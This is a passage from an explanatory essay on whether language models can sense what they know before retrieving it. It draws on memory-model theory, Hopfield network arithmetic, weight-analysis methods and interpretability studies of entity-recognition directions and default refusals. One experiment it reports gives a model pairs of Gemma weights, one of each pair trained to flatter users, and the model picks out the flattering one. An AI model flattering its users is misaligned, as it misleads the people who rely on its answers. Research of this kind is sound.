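In the 1980s several psychologists proposed that people recognise an item by comparing it with everything in memory at once. *Una revisión de modelos de memoria desde el global hasta el bayesiano* (Gomez, 2006) lists SAM, TODAM and MINERVA 2 among the most important of these global matching models. According to *Global matching models of recognition memory* (Clark and Gronlund, 1996), recognition in such models depends only on familiarity, which comes from the match between the item and memory as a whole. The person does not have to find the particular memory.

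Hintzman's model, MINERVA 2, stores each trace separately. In a software version that JuliaHub documents, memory is a table with one row for each trace. To compute an item's familiarity, the model measures its similarity to every trace, cubes each similarity and adds the results. Traces with similarities of 0.9 and 0.3 contribute 0.729 and 0.027, so close matches dominate the total. For recall, the model instead adds up the traces, each weighted by its cubed similarity. Hintzman called the familiarity total the intensity of memory's echo and the weighted sum of traces its content.

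Murdock's model, TODAM, adds every item and every association between two items into a single vector, M, rather than storing separate traces. The familiarity of an item x is the dot product M·x. Because M is a sum, M·x is the total of the matches between x and everything in M. To recall an item's partner, the model applies a different operation to M, which returns a noisy copy of the partner.

A match score summed over the whole store includes memories unrelated to the cue, which add noise. Criss and Koop (2015) write that global matching models succeeded for decades with both recognition and recall before later models added differentiation. This is the assumption that the better a person learns an item, the less its trace resembles other items, and so the less it adds to those items' scores.

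Janet Metcalfe's 1993 model connects match strength with the feeling of knowing. It also stores associations in one composite trace, and it needed a monitor because the numbers in the trace would otherwise spread further and further apart as events were added, fastest when events repeated. For example, if the trace and a new event are lists of numbers that each have a squared length of 1, their sum has a squared length of 2 if they are unrelated and 4 if they are identical. The monitor measures how similar each new event is to the composite trace, and the model gives familiar events less weight when it adds them.

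The monitor outputs a single number with no content. According to Columbia University's page on Metcalfe's research, *Janet Metcalfe, PhD*, the monitor is also responsible for people's judgments about their own memory. Metcalfe applied the model to Korsakoff's amnesia, a severe memory disorder. Patients have inaccurate feelings of knowing as well as poor memories, as Koriat notes in *Metamemory*. A faulty monitor could cause both problems, since the model uses it both to store events and to judge them.

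### Two computations on one set of weights

A Hopfield network, named after the physicist who described it in 1982, is simple enough to show both computations in full. Each neuron is connected to all the others and is either on (1) or off (−1). The weight matrix W is the sum of the outer products ppᵀ over all stored patterns p, so storing a pattern strengthens connections between neurons that agree in that pattern and weakens those between neurons that differ.

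To recall a pattern from an incomplete or damaged version x, the network computes Wx and switches neurons to match the signs of its entries, repeating this until nothing changes. The familiarity score is xᵀWx. W is the sum of ppᵀ over the stored patterns p, and xᵀppᵀx = (p·x)², so the score is the sum of (p·x)² over those patterns.

Suppose a network of four neurons stores p₁ = (1, 1, 1, 1) and p₂ = (1, 1, −1, −1). Its weights are W = [[2, 2, 0, 0], [2, 2, 0, 0], [0, 0, 2, 2], [0, 0, 2, 2]].

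| Input x | (p₁·x)² | (p₂·x)² | Familiarity score, xᵀWx | First step of recall, Wx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1), stored | 16 | 0 | 16 | (4, 4, 4, 4) |
| (1, 1, −1, −1), stored | 0 | 16 | 16 | (4, 4, −4, −4) |
| (1, −1, 1, −1), new | 0 | 0 | 0 | (0, 0, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1, −1), new blend | 4 | 4 | 8 | (4, 4, 0, 0) |

The score separates the stored patterns from the third pattern, but it can't be used to tell which stored pattern matched, because both score 16. The network never stored the blend, yet the blend gets half that score because it agrees with each stored pattern in three places out of four. The score is therefore graded, unlike the monitor in Hart's theory, which, as Koriat points out, implies an all-or-none signal of whether an item is in store. An intermediate score might come from a loose match with several items or a closer match with one.

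The two computations also overlap. The obvious way to get xᵀWx is to compute Wx, which is also the first step of recall, and multiply the result by x. This reduces Wx to a single number and loses the content that recall would keep and repair. *Dynamics and robustness of familiarity memory* (2007) compares a score of this kind with the rate at which the score changes. That rate exists only once the network's state has begun to change, so a judgment based on it would be a by-product of early retrieval, much as in Koriat's theory.

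### Recognising far more than the network can recall

The best argument for treating match strength as a separate signal is that it still works when recall fails completely. Bogacz, Brown and Giraud-Carrier (2001), in *Model of Familiarity Discrimination in the Perirhinal Cortex*, calculated how many patterns a Hopfield network with N neurons can handle when computing match strength and when recalling. They divided the weights by N and removed each neuron's connection to itself. In the four-neuron example, removing those connections lowers every score by the same amount, so the order stays the same.

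If the network has stored P random patterns, a stored pattern contributes about N to its own score, and a new pattern scores about 0. The other patterns add noise with a standard deviation of √(2P). Bogacz and colleagues set the threshold for "familiar" halfway, at N/2. To keep errors below 1%, the threshold must lie at least 2.33 standard deviations from either average:

N/2 ≥ 2.33√(2P), so P ≤ 0.023N²

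The limit for recall is 0.145N patterns. A network of 1,000 neurons could therefore tell about 23,000 stored patterns from new ones, but could recall patterns only if it had stored no more than 145. *Dynamics and robustness of familiarity memory* gives the intuitive reason that familiarity requires one bit per pattern, old or new, whereas recall has to restore the whole pattern.

These limits assume that each neuron is on in about half the patterns. Bogacz and Brown (2002) note that the capacity for recall depends heavily on how sparse the patterns are, while the capacity for familiarity hardly does, so the gap between them could be quite different if only a few neurons are on at a time.

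Bogacz and colleagues say that an "external agency" has to set the Hopfield network's neurons and calculate the score, just as a researcher might calculate something from a transformer's weights that the transformer never uses. So they designed a network that does the calculation itself. Its first layer represents the stimulus, each neuron in the second layer produces a rough signal of whether the stimulus is familiar, and a third layer takes the majority. This halves the capacity, to 0.012N². But the signal passes through only two layers of neurons, which Bogacz and colleagues estimate could take less than 10 milliseconds, while recall in a Hopfield network requires the network to settle.

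They meant this as a model of the perirhinal cortex, on the inner side of the temporal lobe. Damage there impairs the ability to tell familiar objects from new ones. In monkeys, about a quarter of its neurons respond strongly to new objects but weakly or briefly to familiar ones, and the difference appears within 100 milliseconds. Bogacz and colleagues estimated that the human perirhinal cortex could recognise about 10⁸ patterns with one error in a million. In another group's model, CA3, a part of the hippocampus with a similar number of relevant neurons, can recall only about 10⁵. These estimates come from different models and rest on many guesses about the brain, so the ratio between them is only rough.

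The evidence from the brain also supports the idea of two computations on the same weights less than it seems to. The perirhinal model's weights are separate from those used for recall, and the model cannot recall anything. In this account, the brain has a second store that holds only enough information to recognise things. A transformer whose signals of knowing came from such a store would have something closer to Koriat's directory.

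### Stored patterns that resemble one another

The capacity of 0.023N² also assumes that the patterns are random, with each neuron's state independent of the others. Real stimuli share features, and similar memories can together produce a false match. Bogacz and colleagues stored 15 patterns of 50 bits, each sharing a different set of 10 bits with a pattern, A, that they did not store. Their network classified A as familiar in 62.4% of 1,000 runs. Similarly, people who hear a list of words such as "sugar", "sour" and "chocolate" often mistakenly say that "sweet" was on it.

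Bogacz and Brown (2003), in *Comparison of Computational Models of Familiarity Discrimination in the Perirhinal Cortex*, measured how much correlated inputs reduce capacity. In simulations with 200 neurons and an average correlation of 0.04 between inputs, a network of the kind described above could recognise less than a fifth as many patterns as with uncorrelated inputs. Larger networks lost a larger share of their capacity. At a correlation of 0.01, capacity was about 90% of the uncorrelated figure with 100 neurons, 70% with 200 and 50% with 300. Correlations in the perirhinal cortex seem to be about 0.05 or higher, so the earlier estimate of 10⁸ patterns is far too high for a network of this kind.

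This happens because the network uses Hebbian learning, which strengthens connections from active inputs, so features that many stimuli share come to dominate the weights. A new stimulus with those features then looks familiar. Bogacz and Brown compared this with an anti-Hebbian rule, which weakens connections from active inputs and strengthens the others, so that neurons respond less to familiar stimuli. In one of their examples, the changes caused by recurring features cancel out exactly, so the weights can record what is distinctive about each stimulus. With 200 neurons and a correlation of 0.04, the anti-Hebbian network kept almost 90% of its capacity. For a network the size of the human perirhinal cortex, they estimated its advantage at a factor of 1,000 to 10,000.

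Correlation matters at least as much for a language model, because questions about different people's mother tongues can share all their words except the name. Transformers are trained by gradient descent, which is neither of these learning rules, so we can't infer from these networks' capacities how well a transformer could sense a match. But the capacities do show that a useful match signal has to discount what most questions have in common.

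Bogacz and Brown also tested networks that use the same neurons to recognise stimuli and to learn their features. These did even worse than the Hebbian network. At the same size and correlation, they kept less than a sixth of their capacity for uncorrelated stimuli. Bogacz and Brown conclude that the brain probably has a separate network for familiarity. A transformer uses the same weights for many purposes, so this result gives some reason to doubt that it would automatically have an accurate familiarity signal.

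### A familiar question without an answer

The main objection is that match strength is just cue familiarity. When someone asks for Merkel's mother tongue, the input is the question, so the network measures how well the question matches what it has stored. That doesn't necessarily show whether it has stored the answer. In *Metamemory*, Koriat sorts explanations of the feeling of knowing into trace access, heuristics that people apply without noticing, and explicit inference. He counts cue familiarity as one of the heuristics and lists Metcalfe's 1993 work under it.

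The experiments by Schwartz and Metcalfe also support this reading, because familiar cues raised the feeling of knowing and better memory for the answers did not. *Knowing we know before we know* used Reder and Ritter's rapid task with maths problems, some of which people saw many times, and recorded their brain activity to find out when feelings of knowing arise. A person who had practised 23 × 27 until she knew the answer would also find both numbers in 23 + 27 familiar. A match with the numbers alone would suggest that she had the sum in memory too, even if she had never learned it.

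The four-neuron network can illustrate the objection exactly. Let the first two neurons represent a question and the last two its answer. The stored patterns (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, −1, −1) then pair the same question with opposite answers. Suppose a second network has instead stored (1, 1, 1, 1) twice, pairing the question with the same answer both times. We give each network the question with the answer left blank, as (1, 1, 0, 0).

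| | Two opposite answers stored | Same answer stored twice |
|---|---|---|
| Familiarity score for the question alone | 8 | 8 |
| Answer part of Wx | (0, 0) | (4, 4) |
| Familiarity score for the question with the answer (1, 1) | 16 | 32 |
| Part of that score due to the link between them | 0 | 16 |

The question gets the same familiarity score in both networks, but only the second returns an answer. In the first, the two answers cancel out. The scores are the same because, when the answer is blank, xᵀWx uses only the weights that connect parts of the question with one another, not those that connect the question to its answer.

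A defender can reply that familiarity is a form of access to memory. If we remove p₁ from the original network, the familiarity score for the same input falls from 16 to 0, so the score depends on a stored trace. This seems right, but the trace is of the input, so if the input is a question, the network has detected a stored trace of the question.

The reply works better when the input contains a candidate answer. Koriat explains that Hart's theory has some appeal here, because anyone searching for a name needs a way to recognise it, or the search might never end. Perhaps the same mechanism could detect the name before the search finds it. A Hopfield network can use its score to recognise an answer once it has one. Given the question and the answer (1, 1), the second network scores 32: 8 from the question, 8 from the answer and 16 from the link between them. But the network can't compute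 the link's contribution without an answer to test, so the mechanism that recognises a name at the end of a search doesn't automatically detect it at the start.

A network can misjudge even a candidate answer it has been given if it uses the whole score. Kelley and Lindsay, whose experiment Koriat describes, found that people were more confident in an answer, right or wrong, if they had recently met it in an unrelated task, so familiarity with the answer alone had raised their confidence. To judge whether an answer belongs to a question, a network would have to use the link between them and ignore how familiar each is on its own.

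### A signal about the answer

A signal that is about the answer but needs no candidate answer must depend on B, the block of weights that leads from the question c to the answer. In the network that stored the same answer twice, B = [[2, 2], [2, 2]] and c = (1, 1), so Bc = (4, 4), which has a squared length of 32. In the other network, B is all zeros, so Bc has length 0. The length of Bc therefore distinguishes the two networks, which the familiarity of the question could not do.

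This looks like accessibility, since it measures how much of an answer the question brings up. But the squared length of Bc equals cᵀKc, where K = BᵀB, so a network with K among its weights could compute 32 directly from the question without representing (4, 4). It is unclear whether this counts as retrieval, because retrieving the answer and measuring it would give the same number. K would also have to change whenever B did.

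The number still wouldn't show that the answer is correct. If the network had stored (1, 1, −1, −1) twice, the question would produce (−4, −4), and the squared length would again be 32. A network that had firmly linked Australia's capital with Sydney would therefore have a strong signal of knowing, like Koriat's students on deceptive questions.

An MLP layer in a transformer could carry either kind of signal. Its output is the sum of f(kᵢ·x)vᵢ over its cells. If all the values vᵢ shared a small component u, the output would contain u multiplied by the sum of f(kᵢ·x), which is the total match between the input and the layer's keys. Later layers could read this total whatever else the output contained. If only the cells that supply languages shared u, the amount of u would instead reflect how strongly the layer was supplying a language. That would be closer to a signal about the answer, though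 it would also count languages that the words "mother tongue" bring up for any name. Training might produce either arrangement, so researchers who find a signal that separates known names from unknown ones still have to work out which kind it is.

Attention is less suited to passing on match strength, because each head divides its attention into shares that add up to 1. If two positions both have a score q·k/√d of 0, each gets half, and the same happens if both have a score of 5, although the match is far better. The head can preserve the difference only if some other position serves as a fixed reference. For example, a third position whose score is always 0 gets a third of the attention in the first case and about 0.3% in the second.

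Of the three claims in "direct access", this view keeps the claim that a judgment doesn't need retrieval, provided that retrieval means producing an answer and not just taking the first step towards one. It only partly keeps the claim that the judgment responds to the trace. Removing a stored item changes the score, but removing similar items can change it too, and when the cue is only a question, the score depends mainly on traces of the question. Ordinary match strength doesn't satisfy the third claim, that the judgment isn't an inference from the cue. A signal like cᵀKc could satisfy it, because a familiar question with no stored answer would score zero.

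## Whether a stored fact can be read without running retrieval

An analyst, whether a person or a program, can do any arithmetic on a model's weights to investigate whether it has stored Angela Merkel's mother tongue. The network itself uses the weights to transform activations during its forward pass, but it never receives the weights as input. Later layers get only the result of applying a matrix to the current input, not the matrix itself.

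In Hart's theory, the monitor is part of the person who remembers, so when applied to a transformer, the theory concerns the network's own access to its stored facts. An outside analyst has every advantage over the network in examining those facts. If even the analyst must run the model to find out which facts it stores, it is hard to see what a check by the network before retrieval could consist of.

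### One matrix, two sets of facts

The two-fact matrix used earlier, W = [[1, 0], [0.6, 0.8]], stored the value (1, 0) under the key (1, 0) and the value (0, 1) under the key (0.6, 0.8). Storing (1, 0.6) under (1, 0) and (0, 0.8) under (0, 1) gives the same matrix, because the outer products [[1, 0], [0.6, 0]] and [[0, 0], [0, 0.8]] also add up to W. The cue (1, 0) produces (1, 0.6) in both cases, but the 0.6 is interference from the other fact in the first case and part of the correct answer in the second. An analyst who has only W can't tell which pair of facts was stored. For any two keys that don't lie on one line through the origin, some pair of values gives this matrix.

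The outputs need interpreting too. For a given set of keys and values, Garcia and colleagues define a network as storing a fact if its output for the key has a larger dot product with the right value than with any other. Suppose the key (1, 0) stands for Merkel and (0.6, 0.8) for Emmanuel Macron, and the value (1, 0) stands for German and (0, 1) for French. W's output for Merkel is (1, 0.6), which has a dot product of 1 with German and 0.6 with French, so W stores German as her mother tongue. Its output for Macron is (0.6, 1), so it stores French as his. If the codes for the two languages are swapped, the same W stores French as Merkel's mother tongue and German as Macron's.

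Different weights can also store the same facts. Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) point out in *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* that if we transform all the values by an invertible matrix, a matching change to the network's last matrix preserves every fact.

*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) gives a practical example. Ahmed gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of small image classifiers as text, with no tools and no way to run them. One classifier had been trained on CIFAR-10, a standard ten-class image dataset, and Claude correctly found that its outputs fall into two groups, vehicles and animals. When Ahmed renumbered the outputs, Claude found the same two groups in their new places but misinterpreted every pair of classes it described. It had named the outputs in CIFAR-10's usual order, but the weights do not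 specify that output 2 means "airplane". Most of Ahmed's results come from single runs, but the algebra predicts this one.

A language model's file is better labelled, since it includes a vocabulary and tables that link each token to a list of numbers. In the one-layer model that Ma and colleagues used to study the reversal curse, an analyst can use these labels to learn that Alice's husband is Bob by looking up one entry.

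In a deep model, only the input and output ends are labelled. The key for Merkel in layer 15 is whatever the earlier layers produce from her name, so an analyst has to compute those layers to find it. The complete file determines the model's answer to every question, as a program determines its output, but an analyst who works out that answer layer by layer is running the model by hand.

### Projecting weights onto the vocabulary

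One early method multiplies a value in an MLP layer by the output table. This gives every token in the vocabulary a score, as if the value were the model's final activations. Geva and colleagues used these scores to rank next words for each value. The projection requires no input, but it gives only half of a fact. To find out what each key responded to, they had to run the model on its training text.

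The projection also assumes that a value deep in the network is written in the same code as the output. *User as Engram* (Li, 2026) could check this because Li had written the facts into the model and knew what each stored item was for. When Li wrote them using a formula that pushed the prediction towards the answer, the stored lists had a cosine similarity of 0.59 with the answer's entry in the output table, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. When Li instead adjusted the lists by gradient descent until the model recalled the facts better, the similarity fell to between 0.16 and 0.18.

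The answer was still in the weights. In a model of this width (1,536 numbers per token), two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.03. The facts the model recalled best were harder to recognise by projection than the rest, so a weak match with the vocabulary is poor evidence that a fact is missing.

### Splitting the weights into parts

Parameter decomposition tries to divide a network's weights into meaningful parts without starting from a list of facts to look for. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) proposed the first method of this kind. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced a version that needs less compute and is less sensitive to its settings, but still used small models. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applied a further version to a complete language model with four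 layers and 67 million weights.

The method splits each weight matrix into a sum of simple parts, each the outer product of two vectors. There can be more parts than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for facts whose storage overlaps. A second network estimates which parts the model needs at each token of a text. Training then adjusts the parts so that the model needs as few as possible at once, and so that removing any combination of the others hardly changes its predictions. The procedure tests this by searching for the combinations whose removal does the most damage. The method used about 10,000 parts for 24 matrices, and the model needed an average of 205 of them per token.

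This method relies on inputs throughout, because a part can be unnecessary only for some particular text. The two-fact matrix shows how much depends on them. Suppose the only inputs are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and we want two parts that add up to W, with each input needing just one. The part that (0.6, 0.8) doesn't need must give zero for it, and likewise for the other input. This leaves one solution:

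W = [[1, −0.75], [0.6, −0.45]] + [[0, 0.75], [0, 1.25]]

If the inputs are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the only solution is instead [[1, 0], [0.6, 0]] + [[0, 0], [0, 0.8]]. So the weights allow more than one division, and the data determine which one applies. In the first case, Kwon and colleagues' estimator also gives the part for (1, 0) as the trace, using statistics collected by running the network.

Bushnaq and colleagues found parts that do recognisable jobs. They traced how the model closes brackets and how it chooses a possessive pronoun of the right gender, and they edited how it predicts emotions, but none of their case studies is about facts about particular people. The division into parts is also approximate. When they ran the model with only the parts judged necessary, its prediction error rose from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. The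 predictions stayed somewhat close to the original under a 20-step search for damaging combinations, but not under a 160-step search. It remains open whether a larger model would divide into parts that each hold one fact.

### Models trained to describe weights

Several groups have tried to train a model to report what is in a set of weights. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) starts with a language model that has been trained further on new material. It adds an adapter, a small set of extra weights, which lets the model describe how the further training changed it. One of the two tests was to summarise new knowledge. *WaXup* (2026) trains a similar add-on, called an "introspector", across a whole set of such models.

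In these methods, the changed weights produce the description by processing a prompt. This is closer to recall with a very general cue, such as asking someone what they learned at school, than to reading the weights. It is still relevant to direct access, because the model can report something it learned without being given the question that the fact answers. But the model does this by retrieving content, while Hart's monitor was meant to work without retrieving any.

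*W2T* (Han, Neri and colleagues, 2026) avoids running the model. It studies adapters whose effect is a matrix product BA, and trains a separate network to predict from an adapter's weights what the adapter is for and how well it works. This raises another case of underdetermination. For any invertible matrix G, the factors BG and G⁻¹A give the same product as B and A, so the same adapter can be stored in infinitely many forms. *W2T* converts all of these to a single standard form before training. The method needs many other adapters with known labels, and it recovers broad attributes, not single facts.

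*Weight Oracles* (2026) goes further by feeding a small transformer's weight matrices to a language model with 3 billion weights, which has to predict the small model's output for a given input. If the larger model succeeds, it has learned to run the small one internally, so this doesn't avoid running it. One version learned to ignore the MLP weights. A layer adds its output to the activations it receives, and those activations alone were enough to get 45.1% of answers right.

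General-purpose language models can also read some things from weights without special training. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) used Claude Opus 5.5 to repeat experiments that Takehi and colleagues had done with GPT-6 Astra. In one, Claude received the middle layers of small language models, each trained on Python code, romanised Japanese or English, with the tables for characters removed. In all 15 runs, its answer included the attention head that Kundu's measurements had shown to be copying earlier text. Multiplying a head's matrices together shows what it attends to and what it writes, so arithmetic on the weights can reveal such a head. But Claude also answered "English" in all 15 runs, whatever the training language. Astra had named the right language in all six attempts, although Takehi and colleagues reported no controls for lucky guesses.

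In another of Kundu's experiments, Claude had the weights and vocabulary of pairs of Gemma models, with one honest model and one trained to flatter the user in each pair. It picked the flattering model in all six runs, which would happen by chance one time in 64. This suggests that labels help a lot, though the two experiments differ in many other ways.

An analyst who has labels must still be able to do the calculation. *Computation, not weight access* (2026) had language models audit small clinical prediction networks, gave the language models a calculator, and separated the effect of seeing the weights from the effect of being able to compute. It concluded that the audits depended on computation, not weight access. To answer a question about one stored fact, the analyst would mostly have to do the same calculation as the forward pass.

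A network could analyse its own weights if someone gave it a copy of them as text. In the most compact format Kundu tried, each weight took about 2.6 tokens, so Llama-3.2-1B would need more than three billion tokens to read all of its weights. A model that can run programs could instead use one to analyse its weight file. In either case, the model would have to work out what the weights do, just as an outside analyst would.

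### Match scores in the context

Facts in the weights have no known address, which has been the difficulty so far, but a fact in the context has one, at least at first. In the earlier example, where a user writes that the invented Ilse Brandt grew up speaking Frisian, the address is the positions of those words. When the user asks about her language, an attention head compares its query with every key before it reads any of the values, so the match comes before the content, as Hart's theory requires.

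But the head converts the scores to shares with the softmax function and passes on only the shares, which don't preserve the overall strength of the match. Scores of 2, 0 and 0 at three positions give shares of about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11, and so do scores of 12, 10 and 10.

The head computes each share by dividing the exponential of its score by the sum of all the exponentials, which is 9.4 in the first case and about 207,000 in the second. An analyst can print this sum, but the head does not output it.

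Even the full score would not reliably show that the network has stored which language Brandt spoke, because her name could match just as well in a text that never mentions it. Later positions can also attend to "Frisian" and carry the information in their own keys and values, so deleting the original position might not remove it.

### Looking up facts at fixed addresses

A few recent models combine a transformer with a table of stored lists that they look up by address. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes one such design from the company DeepSeek, named Engram but unrelated to the method of Kwon and colleagues. At each position, the model takes the last two tokens and the last three, and uses a fixed calculation called hashing to turn each of these phrases into eight row numbers. The calculation uses only the text, so a computer can identify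 the required rows before the forward pass begins and fetch them in advance.

In Cheng and colleagues' model, the table holds 5.7 billion of the 27 billion weights. When they switched the table off, the model kept 29–44% of its performance on tests of factual knowledge, but 81–93% on tests of reading comprehension. They warn that the model had never been trained to work without the table, so part of the loss may come from the disruption. Still, much of the model's factual recall seems to depend on the table.

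This resembles the computer disk that Koriat used to explain how direct access could work, but it has no directory for checking whether an entry exists. Hashing gives row numbers for any phrase. If someone asks about Ilse Brandt, whom the training text never mentioned, the model still fetches 16 rows, which contain whatever training left there for other phrases.

The model has a gate for such cases. After fetching the rows, it compares them with the activations at that position and computes a number α between 0 and 1:

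α = σ(h·k/√d)

Here h is the list of activations, k is computed from the fetched rows, both are rescaled to a standard size, and d is the number of entries in each. The function σ turns any score into a number between 0 and 1. The model multiplies the fetched content by α before using it, so content that doesn't fit the context has little effect. In the examples Cheng and colleagues show, α is high at the end of familiar phrases such as "Alexander the Great", though they selected the gates with the clearest patterns.

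Attention computes its scores before it retrieves any content, as Hart's theory requires, but softmax then discards the absolute strength of each match. The gate preserves that strength by giving each score its own α, so a poor match gets a low value even if nothing else matches better. However, the gate is computed from the content of the rows, so it depends on what the lookup has returned, which is closer to Koriat's theory.

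Li used this kind of memory to store facts about individual users, such as the name of someone's cardiologist. DeepSeek had released no trained model, so Li trained small ones with up to 1.22 billion weights. To store a fact, Li looked up the 16 rows for the words that should trigger it, such as "my cardiologist is", and changed only those rows. In a test with 16 facts, the gate at the trigger rose from 0.02 to 0.99, and the activations at every other position stayed exactly the same.

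On 262,000 tokens of unrelated text, storing a user's facts raised the prediction error by 0.00005 bits per byte, while an ordinary adapter trained on the same facts raised it by 1.78. The 0.00005 increase presumably comes from passages that use some of the same rows. For facts stored this way, we can identify the weights that hold the trace, and restoring the old rows removes it.

However, the facts are tied to their wording. A fact stored under "My favorite spice is" can't be retrieved with "I love the spice" unless it is stored there too. The table also can't combine two facts. It may return the name of the user's doctor and, separately, that doctor's workplace, but it can't return the answer to "Where does my doctor work?" unless that answer has its own entry. Even separate rows can interfere when all of a user's facts are active together. With 1,000 facts optimised together, the right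 answer came first only about a third of the time, compared with at least 98% when each fact was optimised separately with its own rows.

### Who could check before retrieving

Li's system also contains something very like Koriat's directory. For each user, the server keeps a list of the changed rows and swaps them into the table when that user sends a request. Before running the model, the server could check whether all 16 rows for "my cardiologist is" are on the list. Li uses the list to keep users' facts apart, not to judge what the model knows, but the check would meet Hart's requirements almost literally, since it would respond to the stored item, precede retrieval, and find nothing for a familiar question that has no entry.

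The check would still compare wording. "My doctor is" and "her doctor is" end in the same two words, so they share half their rows, while a different way of asking about the same doctor might share none. The server would also run the check outside the network, so the network would receive the result only if someone added it to the input.

| Where the fact is | What an analyst can check without running the model | What the network can check before reading the content |
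|---|---|---|
| Ordinary weights | General structure, but rarely a single fact in a deep model | Nothing separate from the weights' effect on the input |
| The context | Whether the text contains the fact | How well each key matches, but it passes on only relative shares |
| A hashed table filled by training | Which rows a phrase will use, but not whether they hold a fact about it | Nothing, because the gate needs the fetched rows |
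| A hashed table with a list of written rows | Whether someone stored a fact under that exact wording | Nothing, unless the system supplies the list's result |

Direct access in Hart's full sense is therefore well defined for anyone who can check a record of what has been written to each address in a store. It would also be well defined for a network designed to check that record before reading the content. An ordinary transformer has no such record for the facts in its weights, so at most it could have a signal that arises partway through the forward pass, before it has computed the answer.

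## Where in the forward pass a judgment of knowing appears

Researchers have found several signals of this kind in language models, each at a particular layer and position in the text. For a question about Angela Merkel's mother tongue, a signal at the last token of her name could precede retrieval, at least if loading her attributes doesn't count as retrieval. A signal that appears only after "German" has reached the end of the sentence could simply reflect the answer.

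### Directions for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, searched for a signal at the last token of a name. They asked two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion weights, for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and they dropped the rest.

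They then used sparse autoencoders to express the activations at that token as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large set. A direction is a fixed pattern of numbers, often with a recognisable meaning. They scored each direction by subtracting the share of unknown names that activated it from the share of known names that did. If 90% of known names and 5% of unknown names activate a direction, it scores 0.85.

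To find directions that work for every kind of name, they scored each direction separately on players, films, cities and songs, then ranked it by its lowest score. A direction that scores 0.9 on players but 0.1 on songs therefore ranks below one that scores 0.6 on all four. They also excluded directions that activated on more than 2% of random tokens.

This procedure gave one direction for known names, which "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men" activate, and another for unknown names, which "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men" activate. Titles of 283 songs released after the models' training mostly behaved like unknown names. In the smaller model, which has 26 layers, the best scores rose until about layer 9 and then levelled off. A forum post, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, applied a different tool to the same model in more than one language. It found shared features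 for entities from layer 4 to layer 10, with the most at layer 10.

Ferrando and colleagues also tested whether the model uses these directions. They asked the chat version of Gemma, which sometimes declines to answer when it lacks information, 100 questions about unknown names. When they added a large amount of the unknown-name direction, the 2B model declined almost every time. Adding the known-name direction made it decline slightly less often. The unaltered model declined to answer a question about an invented player called Wilson Brown, but it made up an answer when they added the known-name direction.

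The steering vectors were about twice as large as the activations they were added to, which could disturb a model in many ways. A gentler test changed every matrix that writes to the activations so that none could write in the unknown-name direction. Refusals then fell sharply in the 2B model, so it seems to rely on this direction when it declines normally. The effects were weaker in the 9B model and in Llama 3.1 8B. The directions came from the version of Gemma that preceded chat training, so chat training probably taught the model to decline using a signal it already had.

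The same directions influence recall. In the 2B model, some attention heads in layers 18 and 20 carry attributes from the name to the end of the prompt, and they attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-name direction to a known name reduced this attention, and adding the known-name direction increased it.

This signal is the closest match to Hart's monitor in this research. It comes before the step that selects an attribute and affects whether that step goes ahead, much as Hart thought a monitor saves people from pointless searches. But Hart's monitor checks for the item the person wants, whereas this signal is about the name. The model computes it before combining the name with the rest of a later question, so the signal is the same whether the question asks for Jordan's birthplace or his shoe size.

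The signal also has little effect when someone asks the model directly about its knowledge. When the 2B model had to answer yes or no to questions like "Are you sure you know the player Wilson Brown?", it tended towards yes even for unknown names, and adding either direction shifted its answer only a little.

### Declining by default

A monitor also has to register that something is missing, which is hard without a directory. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes a mechanism in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku that doesn't need one. The model declines to answer by default, and features for known entities, such as Michael Jordan, suppress this default. An unknown name leaves the default in place, so the model doesn't have to detect that the name is unknown.

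This arrangement fails when a name is familiar but the model lacks the fact in question. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* gives the example of Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher whose name can be familiar enough to suppress the refusal even if the model doesn't know what the user asked about him. The model then invents an answer. A monitor would make this mistake if it relied on cue familiarity instead of detecting the requested fact. Familiar cues misled people in a similar way in Schwartz and Metcalfe's experiments.

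*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) shows that familiarity and knowledge can differ greatly. It used probes, small classifiers trained to read a property off a network's activations, on Bielik, a family of Polish language models. In the model with 1.5 billion weights, the probe distinguished famous names from invented ones with an AUROC of about 0.99. AUROC is the chance that the probe ranks a random famous name above a random invented one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Yet the models wrote fluent biographies of invented athletes. Answering questions about familiar people without making things up was much harder for the small model, and performance improved steeply with model size, up to 11 billion weights.

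The signal was also much worse at separating real but obscure names from invented ones (0.65 to 0.82). It therefore depends on how familiar a name is and doesn't show whether the person exists. Whether a model acts on such a signal varies too. Given the same prompts, Gemma-4-12B declined in all five attempts for 24 of 42 invented athletes, 28 of 42 obscure real ones, and only 7 of 42 well-known ones.

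### Predicting accuracy from the question alone

A signal at the end of the question could reflect the particular fact, because by then the model has processed both the name and what the user wants to know. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) recorded the activations at that point, before the model began its answer, and tried to predict from them whether the answer would be right.

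Their probe is very simple. Let μ₁ be the average activations for questions that the model goes on to answer correctly, and μ₀ the average for those it gets wrong. The direction between them is w = μ₁ − μ₀, and a new question with activations h gets the score

(h − μ)·w / ‖w‖, where μ = (μ₀ + μ₁)/2

A positive score means h lies on the side of the correct answers. The researchers computed w from TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, and tested the same direction on other material, including questions about which country a city is in and GSM8K, a set of maths word problems.

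For comparison, they trained a classifier to predict which questions the language model got right, using only the text of each question, converted to numbers by a separate OpenAI model. The classifier had no access to the language model's activations. The table gives AUROC scores, and layers are numbered from 0.

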